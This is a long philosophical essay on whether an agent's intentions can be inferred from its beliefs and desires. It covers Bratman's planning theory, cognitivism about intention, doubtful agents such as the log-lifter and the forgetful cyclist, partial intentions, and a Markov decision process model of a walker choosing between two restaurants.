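# Can an agent's commitments be inferred from its beliefs, or must they be modelled separately?

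## What is a commitment, and what would it mean to infer one from beliefs?

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something. A person who intends to go to a concert on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. She turns down other invitations for the evening, works out which train to take, and keeps to the plan unless something gives her reason to reconsider. Philosophers of action call this settledness commitment. They have disagreed for decades about whether it is a distinct state of mind or only some combination of belief and desire.

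The disagreement matters to anyone trying to understand a person's actions by watching her, because they must decide which mental states to look for. The standard mathematical models of choice include counterparts of belief and desire but nothing that obviously corresponds to intention.

### Belief, desire and intention

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is true or false depending on whether the world is that way. Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, someone who thinks a concert will probably sell out might have a credence of 0.8 that it will.

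A person can desire an outcome without having decided to pursue it. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, a study of how ordinary people tell the two apart, describe a woman who wants world peace but plans no steps towards it. She might also want to scream at her boss even though she has firmly decided not to. A person has an intention once she has decided what to do. In another of their examples, a diner wonders whether to order a hamburger or a slice of pizza, wants both, and decides on the hamburger. When the waiter arrives, she orders it without deliberating again.

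A person can have conflicting desires without being irrational. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) describes wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. Intending to do both, however, would be irrational. Bratman gives a practical explanation: people settle on things in advance so that they can coordinate what they do later, with themselves and with others, and a plan that nobody could carry out doesn't help them coordinate.

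The two states also differ in what satisfies them. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) retells Roderick Chisholm's story of a man who sets out to buy poison to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. If the man wanted his uncle dead, that desire is satisfied, but his intention to poison him is not.

A desire can be about anything, whereas people mostly intend their own actions. One can want a particular athlete to win, but it sounds odd to intend it unless one means to do something about it, such as paying for a coach. When Malle and Knobe sampled news text, 98 percent of the uses of "intend", "plan" and "decide" concerned the agent herself, against 63 percent for "want", "wish" and "hope". Some philosophers allow intentions about other things, so this strong tendency in usage probably shouldn't be part of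 the definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing a thing intentionally. The dispute about commitment mostly concerns intention for the future. Bratman recommends starting with it, partly because it sounds strained to say that someone intends what they are already doing.

### Promises and self-binding

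In everyday speech a commitment is often a promise. A promise creates an obligation, which the promiser owes to the people who received the promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. An intention creates no such obligation, so the diner who changes her mind and has the pizza wrongs nobody. Malle and Knobe state that commitment in their sense involves no promise to anyone, even to oneself. A promise can also exist without the intention, as when someone promises to repay a loan but has no plan to do so. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues call the individual state "self-commitment" to distinguish it from the joint commitment of partners in a shared task.

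Economists use the word in another sense. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reviews commitment devices, which are arrangements that penalize or rule out some of a person's later choices so that she will stick to a plan she might otherwise abandon. In one of its examples, a runner named Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The classic case is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and still get home. The constraint is external, so Rachel still faces the penalty at mile six even if she has lost all interest in running, and the ropes still hold Ulysses after he has changed his mind. The device is meant to protect an intention, and most intentions have no such device.

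### A walker between two restaurants

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues built a computer game based on Buridan's ass, the puzzle in which a donkey midway between two equally good piles of hay starves because it has no reason to choose either. Players steered a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally desirable restaurants. In a simpler version, a walker stands on a street between two restaurants, ten paces from each. The food is equally good, both places are open, and she has time for one lunch. After a moment she sets off for the left one.

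Suppose a woman wants lunch soon and believes there is one restaurant ten paces to her left and another ten paces to her right. Both lunches appeal to her equally, so her beliefs and desires don't favour going left. If she intends to eat at the left restaurant, that intention can't simply be her strongest desire. Bratman counts such cases among the purposes of planning, since people sometimes have to settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires don't rank. Once she has settled on the left restaurant, she can tell a friend where to meet her, and she stops thinking about the other menu.

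It is not obvious that she intends to go to the left restaurant. She may have decided before moving, or she may have drifted a step to the left for no reason, which made the left restaurant nearer and therefore the better choice. A passer-by could not tell which had happened from watching her walk. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, has defended roughly this kind of drifting as a solution to Buridan's puzzle.

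### Constitution and evidence

To ask whether the walker's commitment can be inferred from her beliefs is to ask two different things.

One question, about constitution, is whether two agents who share every belief, or every belief and every desire, could still differ in what they intend. If they couldn't, then beliefs (or beliefs and desires) fix intentions. Donald Davidson's early view was of this kind. He held that having an intention consists in having a desire for some goal and a belief about how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports that philosophers of action now widely reject this reduction, many of them for reasons connected with Bratman's planning theory, which treats intentions as a distinct kind of state with its own role in plans. The reduction still has defenders, including Sinhababu (2013), who argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention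 Explains Everything* that intentions are desire-belief pairs.

Whether beliefs and desires fix intentions depends on which beliefs count. Suppose two walkers stand midway between two restaurants, one having decided on the left restaurant and the other on the right. They can agree completely about distances, opening hours and food. If only those beliefs count, the walkers are a counterexample to the claim that beliefs and desires fix intentions. But the first walker presumably also believes that she is going to eat on the left, and the second that she is going to eat on the right. If beliefs about one's own future conduct count too, the walkers' beliefs differ and the counterexample fails. Cognitivists about intention, who think that an intention just is a belief of that sort, will say that the walkers differed in this belief all along. Davidson's early view used beliefs about means instead,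 such as the belief that walking left leads to lunch, which both walkers hold.

The other question is whether knowing what someone believes, and perhaps seeing what she does, gives an observer enough evidence to work out what she intends. Malle and Knobe open with an example in which Brian talks to his friends about marrying Lisa, writes about it in his diary and lights up when the topic arises. Lisa can't see his commitment directly, and wonders whether he merely wishes to propose or has decided to. According to Malle and Knobe, people in her position look for early investments (a ticket bought in advance), for alternatives given up, and for a willingness to face other people's disapproval if the plan falls through, as when someone announces it in public.

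Malle and Knobe tested this by asking students to fill in a missing verb in a sentence about a woman moving to Europe. When told that she "has already given notice", 84 percent chose an intention verb, such as "plans" or "intends". When the sentence mentioned only that the move was for next year, 41 percent did, and when it described a childhood dream of moving some day, 15 percent did. The experiment did not measure how often such inferences are right. Malle and Knobe also put aside the question of what intentions are, and their results don't depend on the answer.

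Either answer can be yes while the other is no. Suppose first that Sinhababu is right that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. An observer still has to find out which desires and beliefs a person has, and the person's behaviour may fit several sets equally well. Bryan and colleagues face this problem with commitment devices. Someone who buys in bulk may only want to save trips to the shop, or she may be locking in a plan she expects to be tempted to drop, as some people do when they buy a long gym membership instead of a short one. An observer can't tell which from the terms of the purchase. Bryan and colleagues conclude that identifying a commitment device requires looking at motives as well as choices, and they admit that this is awkward for a discipline based on observable choice.

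Even if Bratman is right that the intention is a further state, it may be easy to detect. If the walker tells her friend on the phone to meet her at the left restaurant, anyone listening will have little doubt about what she intends. An observer who knew only her beliefs, including that she expects to be sitting in the left restaurant in five minutes, might also guess the intention with some confidence, even if the expectation is only a by-product of it. So a proof that observers can't recover intentions from behaviour wouldn't show that intentions are a separate kind of state, and an argument that they are separate wouldn't show that they are hard to infer.

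### The walker as a decision problem

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), a paper on the logic of intention, describes the dominant view before the 1980s as recognising two kinds of mental state, belief-like and desire-like.

On that view, as *Intention as Commitment toward Time* puts it, rational action is whatever leads to the most desirable outcome given the agent's beliefs. The usual mathematical model for such choices over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Dark control*, which applies the model to the brain, lists its parts as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a set of transition probabilities. Most versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

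The walker's paving stones are numbered from −10 at the left restaurant to +10 at the right one, with the midpoint at 0. The state is the stone she is standing on, and her actions are a step left and a step right. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing on each stone after each action, and here a step always goes where she aims it. The reward function measures how good each state or action is for her, with 1 for reaching either door and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lunch *d* steps away is worth 0.9<sup>*d*</sup> to her now.

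A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward on average. At the midpoint both directions are worth 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so any mixture of left and right is optimal. Solvers commonly break the tie evenly, and *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* describes agents that choose equally valuable moves with equal probability. After one step to the left, the left lunch is worth 0.9<sup>9</sup>, about 0.39, and the right one 0.9<sup>11</sup>, about 0.31. The optimal policy from there is to keep going left, and the difference in value grows with each step.

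The walker's desires, including conflicting ones, go into the reward function. Her beliefs about what her steps will do go into the transition probabilities, and if she were unsure where she stood, a modeller could add credences about which stone she was on. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues point out that in this framework a complicated set of desires is just a complicated reward function, and that the model includes no further mental state.

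The MDP's policy doesn't represent the walker's intentions. It does resemble a plan taken abstractly, which Bratman says may be something like a partial function from circumstances to actions, but he uses "plan" for the state of mind of having one. The policy covers every stone on the street, including those on the right that she will never step on, and it follows from the rewards and transition probabilities (plus a rule for ties) without any record of her having made up her mind. Because what happens next in an MDP depends only on the present state and action, the model can include such a record only if someone puts it in the state. A walker who has just settled on the left restaurant and one who hasn't yet thought about it are both on stone 0, so the model represents them identically. A modeller can enlarge the state to include "has settled on the left", but that represents the commitment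 separately. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does something similar in its design for an artificial agent, where each intention has its own conditions for persisting and ending.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it under the stated assumptions. A single walk to the left is compatible with the walker liking both restaurants equally and with her slightly preferring the left one. More observations would distinguish these cases. For example, if she goes left on about half of a thousand days, she has no steady preference. But no number of walks would reveal the size of the reward, because a walker who follows the optimal policy takes exactly the same steps whether each lunch is worth 1 or 5.

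Watching her walk doesn't reveal her commitment either, at least on this street. Suppose one walker settles on a restaurant at random each day and then goes there. Another never settles on one, but takes a random first step and then heads for whichever door is nearer. Over a thousand undisturbed lunchtimes, they produce the same pattern of walks. To tell them apart, an observer would have to do more than watch, such as push the walker a few paces back the other way or ask her where she is going.

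## Can someone intend an end without believing they will achieve it?

The walker who settles on the left restaurant has no reason to doubt that she will eat there. People often settle on an end with much less confidence, as climbers do when they set off for a summit that most parties fail to reach. If these climbers really intend to reach the summit, a complete list of their beliefs about their own future would leave out that commitment, because it wouldn't include "I will reach the summit".

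Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, calls the claim that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it the "Strong Belief Thesis". This is the weak form of cognitivism about intention, and it follows from the strong form, which says that the intention is the belief. The thesis doesn't require certainty. A traveller can believe that she will be in New York this afternoon and accept that she could be wrong. A counterexample therefore needs someone who intends to do something without having even an uncertain belief that she will do it.

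### Four agents in doubt

Donald Davidson gave the best-known example. A man presses hard as he writes because he wants ten legible carbon copies, but he has no confidence that the impression is reaching the tenth sheet. Davidson says that if all ten copies come out, the man has made them intentionally.

Davidson was arguing about actions in progress, specifically against the idea that people always know what they are intentionally doing. His example needs two further steps to count against the Strong Belief Thesis. First, the man must intend to make ten copies as well as make them intentionally, and Bratman denies, partly because of an example about a video game, that doing something intentionally always involves intending to do it. Second, the example must extend to the future. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, extends it by supposing that the man intends now to make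 ten copies later and doesn't yet believe that he will succeed. Speaks (2009), in the lecture notes *Davidson on pure intending*, recounts Davidson's own future case, in which a man intends to make a will that provides for his children but doesn't believe that he will get it done. Speaks asks whether the men in these cases really have those intentions, and most of the later dispute is about that question.

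Kieran Setiya's case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns a patient recovering from paralysis. Movement is slowly returning to his hand, but he isn't sure whether he can clench his fist yet. He tries to do it with his hand anaesthetised and behind his back, so he can't see or feel the result. The fist closes. He seems to have clenched it intentionally, and to have intended exactly that, although he may not have believed it was happening. The copier at least knows that he is pressing on the paper, but the patient is unsure about even the simplest bodily movement involved, so there is no simpler action he can be sure he is performing.

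The third agent is Bratman's forgetful man, who intends to post some bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows how bad his memory is. In another version, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is on the bike. He could easily stop if he remembered, but he doubts whether he will try to when the time comes.

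Brunero adds the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log on his front porch but is agnostic about whether he will manage. He doubts that his effort will be enough, whereas the cyclist doubts that he will make the effort at all. This difference matters for the replies.

Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether these people have the intentions. A golfer who sinks a very hard putt and says "I intended to make that" sounds as if she is bragging, which Gilbert Harman took as a sign that intending implies confidence. But she can cancel the suggestion of confidence by adding that she didn't really think she would make it. It would also sound odd for her to say that she had no intention of making it. Brunero mentions both observations but relies little on either.

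### Doubting, expecting to fail, and believing it impossible

None of these four agents expects to fail. The log-lifter has suspended judgement, which usually means having a middling credence. Alonso reports a traditional rule of thumb that puts it between 0.33 and 0.66. Someone who believes she will fail has a much lower credence in success, perhaps 0.1, and someone who believes success is impossible has a credence of 0. An argument that people can intend an end while doubting they will achieve it doesn't show that they can intend it while believing they will fail or that success is impossible.

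Davidson held that someone can intend an end without believing they will achieve it, but not while believing they won't. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, quotes his position that what a person intends must be consistent with what the person believes. A man who is trying to make ten legible carbon copies, but is unsure he will succeed, passes this test because nothing he believes rules out success. If he were convinced that only six would come out, he would fail it, even if he thought ten were physically possible. Davidson added that beliefs only narrow the options, and that consistency with them "does not help select one". If he is right, an observer could use someone's beliefs to rule out some intentions, but not to work out which of the remaining ones she has.

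Kirk Ludwig argues in *Impossible Doings* (1992) that people can intend to do even what they believe is impossible. In his example, a man's car has a dead battery and is blocking in an angry neighbour. To pacify the neighbour, the man turns the key, believing that the car can't possibly start. Ludwig holds that he intends to start it. In *Trying the Impossible* (1995), Ludwig defends the general claim against Fred Adams, who argued that nobody can try to do what they believe is impossible. Adams objected that something has to make an attempt an attempt at one thing and not another. If belief in the possibility of success is unnecessary, he argued, Ludwig could be trying to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing the abstract of his paper.

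The dead battery example is not very convincing, because an intention to turn the key explains everything the man does. He wants to calm his neighbour, and being seen to turn the key is enough for that. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is harder to redescribe this way. A person can be as certain as possible that he will break under torture, and yet be determined not to. His resistance isn't for show, and he may plan for it, for instance by deciding which questions he will refuse to answer. However, Anscombe describes someone who is certain he will fail, which is a little different from believing that holding out is impossible.

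In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri tested whether people without philosophical training attribute intentions to agents who believe their task is impossible. They gave each of 540 adults in the United States one of five short stories, including versions of the torture, dead-battery and lifeguard cases (the last, from Irving Thalberg, is about resuscitating a swimmer who seems beyond help). In each story the agent believed the task was either possible or impossible, then announced that they would do it. Participants rated the statement that the agent intended to do it on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.32 when the agent thought the task possible and 5.25 when the agent thought it impossible, still well above the midpoint of 4.

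In a second experiment, a physicist named Sabrina says that a mathematical proof is impossible but that she will solve it. Asked to choose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94 percent of participants said that she does. Only 46 percent, about what guessing would produce, chose "actually does intend" when the alternative was "is only telling herself she intends". The researchers then repeated that version, adding that Sabrina cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and the figure rose to 82 percent.

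Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of intention allows people to intend what they believe impossible. They concede that participants may never have fully accepted that the tasks were impossible. The wording is also a problem, because a listener could take Sabrina's statement "I will solve the proof" as a sign that part of her believes it. If so, the experiments show that people accept agents with inconsistent beliefs more than they show that people accept intention without belief in success. The jump from 46 to 82 percent is still informative, because people changed their minds in response to evidence that she had reorganised her work around the goal.

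### Does the agent only intend to try?

Harman and David Velleman defended the Strong Belief Thesis by redescribing what the doubtful agents intend. On their view, the log-lifter intends only to try to lift the log. He believes that he will try, so his intention comes with a matching belief.

Brunero points out that Harman needs the man to intend to try to lift the log without also intending to lift it. But people who say "I intend to try to lift it" often mean that they intend to lift it and doubt they will succeed, and on that reading the thesis is still false.

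David Pears and Hugh McCann asked whether someone who tries and fails has acted as he intended. If the log-lifter meant only to try, he fulfils his intention completely by heaving for a minute and giving up, even though the log hasn't moved. That seems wrong, since he set out to clear the porch. The forgetful agents raise a further difficulty, because they may not even try. If the man with the bills walks past the postbox thinking about something else, he hasn't tried to post them. He knows he is prone to this, so he may not believe that he will try, and then an intention to try violates the thesis just as an intention to post the bills does.

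Brunero's own objection turns on means-end coherence, the requirement to intend the means one believes necessary to an intended end, or else give up the end. It goes like this:

1. The man thinks that he can't get the log up unless he intends to bend his knees.
2. He doesn't intend to bend his knees, and he hasn't given up on the log. Intuitively this is incoherent.
3. But he may also believe that he can *try* to lift the log without bending his knees. He did so last time, when he tried with straight legs and failed.
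4. So if he intends only to try, he isn't failing to intend any means that he believes necessary to his end, and the incoherence disappears.

The same goes for the cyclist, who has to turn left at Bookstore Lane to reach the bookstore but doesn't have to turn left to try to reach it. This objection is a particular problem for cognitivists. Many of them want the Strong Belief Thesis because they hope to explain means-end coherence as a requirement on beliefs, but if they save the thesis in this way, they can no longer explain why the log-lifter is incoherent.

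Velleman handles the case differently, by taking "intend" to be ambiguous between plan-states, which concern outcomes the agent regards as settled, and goal-states, which concern outcomes she is pursuing but doesn't regard as settled. The log-lifter has lifting the log as a goal but not as a plan, and only plans involve belief. Brunero replies that goals are also subject to means-end coherence. A man whose goal is to lift the log, and who thinks he must bend his knees to lift it, is incoherent if he doesn't intend to bend them.

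In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer defends "intends to try" by giving a more demanding account of trying. Archer first points out that cognitivists aren't describing everyday usage. In everyday English a spider can count as an insect, and zoologists aren't mistaken when they use the word more narrowly. Cognitivists may likewise reserve "intend" for cases where the agent believes she will succeed, provided that the narrower sense is theoretically useful.

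Archer then proposes a Good Faith Requirement: a person is trying to do something only if she does everything that she believes is necessary for it and correctly believes is entirely up to her. The log-lifter believes that bending his knees is necessary, and bending them is up to him. So he can't try to lift the log without bending them, and if he intends to try but doesn't intend to bend his knees, he is means-end incoherent in the ordinary way. Archer can agree with Brunero that last week's straight-legged lift was an attempt, as long as the man hadn't yet learned that his knees mattered, while denying that the same lift would be an attempt today.

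This seems to meet Brunero's objection in the log case, but it sets a demanding standard for trying. By this standard, a student who skips a chapter she believes she has to read isn't trying to pass the exam, though most people would say she is trying, only not very hard.

The cyclist is a harder case. Archer counts something as up to a person only if that person is confident of overcoming every obstacle to it, including internal ones such as a bad memory. The cyclist isn't confident that he will remember to turn at Bookstore Lane, so turning isn't entirely up to him, and trying to reach the bookstore doesn't require turning. The Good Faith Requirement therefore gives no reason to call him incoherent if he doesn't intend to turn, yet he seems just as incoherent as the log-lifter with straight legs.

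If Archer is right about the log, the change of description makes little difference to an observer. The man believes that he will do everything in his power to lift the log, and an observer can learn nearly as much from that belief as from a belief that he will succeed. The forgetful man doesn't even believe that he will make an effort, since he expects that he may well do nothing.

### Partial belief

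Pears and Setiya kept a link between intention and belief but made it a matter of degree. Pears required only that the agent give her intention some chance of producing the action, because he thought a person can intend to climb Everest while considering it extremely difficult. Alonso reads him as requiring only a credence above 0. Setiya required that, in forming an intention, the agent become more confident that she will act as intended than she would otherwise be. A cyclist meets both conditions if his credence that he will stop at the bookstore goes from 0.05 to 0.4 when he decides to stop there.

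Requiring a credence above 0.5 would be too strict, because someone who suspends judgement about whether they will lift a log, with a credence of 0.4, can still intend to lift it. Alonso mentions a threshold of 0.33 as a compromise, which would allow agents to intend an end when they suspend judgement about achieving it, but not when they expect to fail.

Alonso doesn't deny that intentions involve some credence in success, but objects that a credence can't explain how people build one plan on another, which is what made belief attractive to cognitivists. Suppose someone intends to visit New York next weekend and, assuming she will be there, arranges dinner with an old friend. If her intention includes a belief that she will be in New York, that belief can serve as the assumption. Now suppose it includes only a credence of 0.4. If she is consistent, she has a credence of 0.6 that she will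 be at home, so other things being equal, she should be readier to plan on being at home and fixing the garage door.

But she might value seeing the friend so much that planning the dinner is worthwhile even if the probability of being in New York is only 0.4. Alonso considers whether this rescues the view. On the best version, her credences and values together lead her to fully assume that she will be in New York, and she plans on that assumption. But the assumption is then a further state, based partly on what she values, and her plans rest on it rather than on the credence inside the intention. It is also doubtful that people have all the necessary evaluations whenever they base one plan on another. Alonso prefers to say that planners *rely* on succeeding, where reliance is an attitude that doesn't require belief and isn't part of the intention.

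If a credence of 0.3 is enough for intending, the agent may have a credence of 0.7 that she won't do it, which can be high enough to count as believing that she won't. Pears's view therefore allows a person to intend something while rationally believing that she will fail, which Davidson ruled out. Partial belief also can't explain why it is irrational to intend two incompatible things, since someone can consistently have a credence of 0.4 in each of two incompatible outcomes.

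So the partial view may well be true of all four doubtful agents, but an observer can infer less from it than from the original thesis. Either the cyclist or his sceptical wife could have a credence of 0.4 that he will stop at the bookstore. The rise in confidence that Setiya describes is more useful evidence, but only to someone who also knows how confident the cyclist was before he decided.

### Knowing what is in progress

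Michael Thompson and Will Small answered Davidson differently, by looking at the grammar of "he is making ten copies". A sentence of that form can be true of someone who never finishes. Kirley (2022) explains in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that a person may be driving to a friend's house even if an accident stops her from arriving, and even while she is taking a wrong turn. Thompson and Small hold that an agent knows what she is in the middle of doing, and that this doesn't require knowing that she will succeed.

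They distinguish two copiers. The ordinary copier writes on the top sheet, checks the stack, removes whatever copies came out and repeats this until he has ten. He knows all along that he is making ten copies, even if the first impression reaches only the sixth sheet. Kirley calls the other the Desperate Copier because he gets only one attempt. Thompson and Small concede that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally if he succeeds. Thompson compares him to someone who wins a lottery.

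Kirley argues that this confuses a surprising success with a fluke. Someone who calls a coin toss correctly wins by luck, not intentionally. The same is true of someone who names a number and wins unless a die lands on it, even though she has five chances in six and won't be surprised to win. A dancer who has often performed a difficult move in rehearsal may be so nervous on the night that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will have done it intentionally, because she knew how. The Desperate Copier resembles the dancer, since his success would show a repeatable ability to make ten copies at once.

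Kirley's distinction seems right, and the one-shot form of Davidson's case survives it. Even without that distinction, Thompson's approach fits intentions for the future less well than actions under way. The man who intends to post his bills tomorrow has no action obviously in progress tonight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson replies that intentions for the future also concern only an action's being in progress. But a man who expects to forget the bills altogether has reason to doubt that posting them will ever be in progress.

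### Partial intentions

Richard Holton proposed that intentions, like beliefs, can be partial. In his example, a man finds a fallen tree across his driveway. He plans to lever it away with a crowbar, to cut it up with a chainsaw if that fails, to drag it off with his car if the chainsaw fails, and as a last resort to call an expensive tree-removal service. He can't intend outright to move the tree in all four ways, because he knows that once one method has worked there will be no tree left for the others. Holton says the man partially intends each.

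The other main example combines forgetfulness with a backup plan. A cyclist will lose his borrowing privileges unless he returns or renews some overdue library books by the end of the day. He would rather drop them off on the way home, but after a seminar he is likely to be thinking about ideas and ride past the library. He could renew them online, but the password is on his desk at home. So he sets off for the seminar with both the books and his laptop.

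According to Holton, someone partially believes something when she treats both its truth and its falsity as live possibilities. An intention is partial when the agent has at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. Partial beliefs can be reasonable even when they are incompatible, and Holton thinks partial intentions can be too. That would explain why the cyclist can plan both to return the books and to renew them without being irrational.

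Under this definition, an intention is partial because the agent has a backup plan, not merely because he doubts he will succeed. The log-lifter is unsure of success, but if lifting is his only plan, he intends outright to lift the log. Holton can accept that, since he thinks intending something requires at most a partial belief that one will do it. So partial intentions don't help defend the Strong Belief Thesis in the log case.

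Carl Ginet, reviewing Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, doubts that Holton's examples call for a new kind of intention. The man with the tree can have one complete plan to lever it with the crowbar, use the chainsaw if that doesn't work, and so on down the list. If the crowbar works, the remaining steps no longer apply, and no part of the plan conflicts with another. The cyclist likewise intends to return the books if he remembers and to renew them if he doesn't.

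In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer rejects a conditional account close to Ginet's. On that account, the cyclist intends to return the books, and also intends that if he doesn't return them, he will renew them. "If not returned, then renewed" is logically equivalent to "returned or renewed". Returning the books would make that true without the laptop, so the account can't explain why it would be irrational to leave the laptop at work. Ginet's version is less vulnerable to this objection because its conditions are about remembering. The cyclist doesn't know which condition will hold, so he needs to carry both the books and the laptop to be ready for either.

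Archer also thinks that Holton describes the cases that call for a theory of partial intention but doesn't supply the theory. A person who is 45 percent confident that she will be promoted is committed to being 55 percent confident that she won't be, but she may never have had the second thought. A partial belief is therefore not a pair of mental states, so the comparison with belief gives no reason to define partial intentions as coming in groups. Archer proposes instead that the cyclist intends to try to return the books and intends to try to renew them. Trying one doesn't exclude trying the other, so these intentions are consistent, and each still requires him to pack what he needs.

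This is a better use of "intends to try" than the original one, because the cyclist does hold back from settling on either method. The chance that he will forget about the library is still a problem, because he then won't try to return the books, and he packs the laptop because he expects that he may forget. Ginet's conditional plan fits him more closely, and it needs neither partial intentions nor a belief that he will try.

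### Which belief conditions survive the cases

The table lists the candidate conditions, roughly from the most demanding to none at all. It includes two not yet discussed, Robert Audi's requirement that the agent believe the action is probable and Alfred Mele's weaker requirement that she not believe she will probably fail. Suppose that the copier, the patient, the log-lifter and the forgetful agents each have a credence of 0.4 in success, a climber on Everest has a credence of 0.1, and the driver with the dead battery has a credence of 0. "Yes" means that the agent could have the intention under that condition.

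| What intending requires | Copies, fist, log | Bills, bookstore | Climber who expects to fail | Dead battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full belief in success (Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*) | No | No | No | No |
| Full belief that one will try (Harman, Velleman, Archer) | Yes, but only as an intention to try | No, if the agent may not even try | Yes, but only as an intention to try | Disputed between Ludwig and Adams |
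| Knowledge of what is in progress (Thompson, Small) | Yes for the copier who can repeat, no for the one with a single go | Doubtful | Yes, once she is climbing | Doubtful |
| Belief that success is probable (Audi), or credence above 0.5 | No | No | No | No |
| No belief that one will probably fail (Mele) | No, since failure is likelier than success | No, for the same reason | No | No |
| Credence above 0.33 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
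| No outright belief that one will fail (Davidson) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More confidence than one would otherwise have (Setiya) | Yes, if deciding raised it | Yes, if deciding raised it | Yes, if deciding raised it | No |
| Any credence above 0 (Pears) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No condition (Ludwig) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

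## Are intentions themselves a kind of belief?

Despite the log-lifter and the forgetful cyclist, many philosophers still think that intending involves believing. They reason that if an intention were a belief about one's own future, this would explain why people announce their intentions by stating what they are going to do, why they plan the rest of the week around those statements as if they were facts, and why they usually know what they are about to do without looking for evidence.

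People also make predictions about themselves that aren't intentions, and any cognitivist has to explain the difference. A student who hasn't studied may say "I am going to fail this exam" with dread. Another may say it cheerfully, because failing will impress someone he is in love with. Marušić and Schwenkler, who take the sentence from Anscombe, hold that both students believe they will fail but only the cheerful one intends to.

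### Predicting and deciding

Marušić and Schwenkler call the anxious student's belief theoretical, because it rests on her view that the evidence makes failure likely. They call the cheerful student's belief practical, because it rests on the view that failure is worthwhile. An intention, in their view, is simply a practical belief. If asked "Why are you going to fail?", the anxious student will mention causes, such as the chapters she skipped, while the cheerful one will explain the point of failing.

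Marušić and Schwenkler also have to apply the test to side effects. Suppose Petra intends to fly to Paris and knows that her flight will contribute to global warming. They argue that she doesn't intend the pollution, even though she took it into account when she decided, because her belief about it didn't come from practical reasoning. Practical reasoning works out means to ends. Buying a ticket is a means to getting to Paris, but the pollution isn't a means to anything she wants. She expects it only because she knows that aeroplanes pollute.

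David Velleman, who also identifies intentions with beliefs, distinguished accepting something in order to reflect the truth from accepting it in order to make it true. In his theory, as Ratoff (2023) explains in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, agents are by nature moved to act as they expect to. Petra's belief that she will fly to Paris therefore helps cause her to fly there.

Weak cognitivism holds that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it, but that the intention and the belief are different states. Clark, who defends this view in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, compares the intention to a planet and the belief to its star. Nothing counts as a planet unless it orbits a star, but the star isn't the planet or a part of it. If a woman intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, her belief about where she would sleep was false, but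 it sounds wrong to call her intention false. Marušić and Schwenkler admit that it sounds awkward. Their explanation is that anyone who wants to talk her out of the parlour will argue that sleeping there is a bad idea, and people don't usually describe that as showing that something is false.

Clark's main argument against the strong form uses Sarah Paul's example of Anna Karenina. Anna decides to end her affair because of the harm to her children and her reputation, but anyone who understood her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband could tell that she wouldn't even try. Clark thinks Anna believes she will end it but doesn't intend to, because she never became committed to doing it. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that these facts also give reason to doubt that she believes it. She probably wouldn't tell her lover she was leaving him if he asked, and she doesn't treat the break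 as settled when she makes plans. Clark replies that Anna shows no uncertainty, and that a man who skips his law classes to play the guitar can believe he wants to be a lawyer even though he may not really want to.

Paul's example leaves out the facts that would settle this. If Anna has started looking for somewhere to live, it is hard to deny that she believes she is leaving, and it also becomes harder to deny that she intends to. *Intention as Belief* (2021) presents a view on which, in the basic case, intending to act, believing that one will and being on course to do it are the same thing, so intention and belief can't separate in the way Clark supposes.

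Clark adds a further condition, because someone can believe she will act, and be on course to act, without intending to. For example, an employee who would love to scold her boss may know that her self-control won't last and conclude that sooner or later she will scold him. She expects to do it but doesn't intend to. The example counts against Paul Grice's version of weak cognitivism, in which the agent "wills" the action and infers from this that she will perform it.

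According to Clark, the employee lacks a *directive* answer to the question of what she will do, meaning an answer that settles what the truth will be. A *receptive* answer is an attempt to find out the truth. Maggie Fitzgerald, a fictional prizefighter, would answer receptively if she concluded from her past bouts that she will go down in the third round. If she accepts a gambler's money to lose in that round, she reaches the same conclusion directively. Clark applies this distinction to the cyclist, whose directive answer to whether he will stop at the bookstore is yes and whose receptive stance is "I don't know".

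This preserves the claim that intending entails believing, but makes it much less informative. Critics who deny that the cyclist believes he will stop mean roughly that he wouldn't count on it, and Clark agrees that he wouldn't. Clark also says full directive beliefs differ from "mere plans" only in the agent's degree of conviction. Bratman could accept nearly all of this and still decline to call the cyclist's plan a belief.

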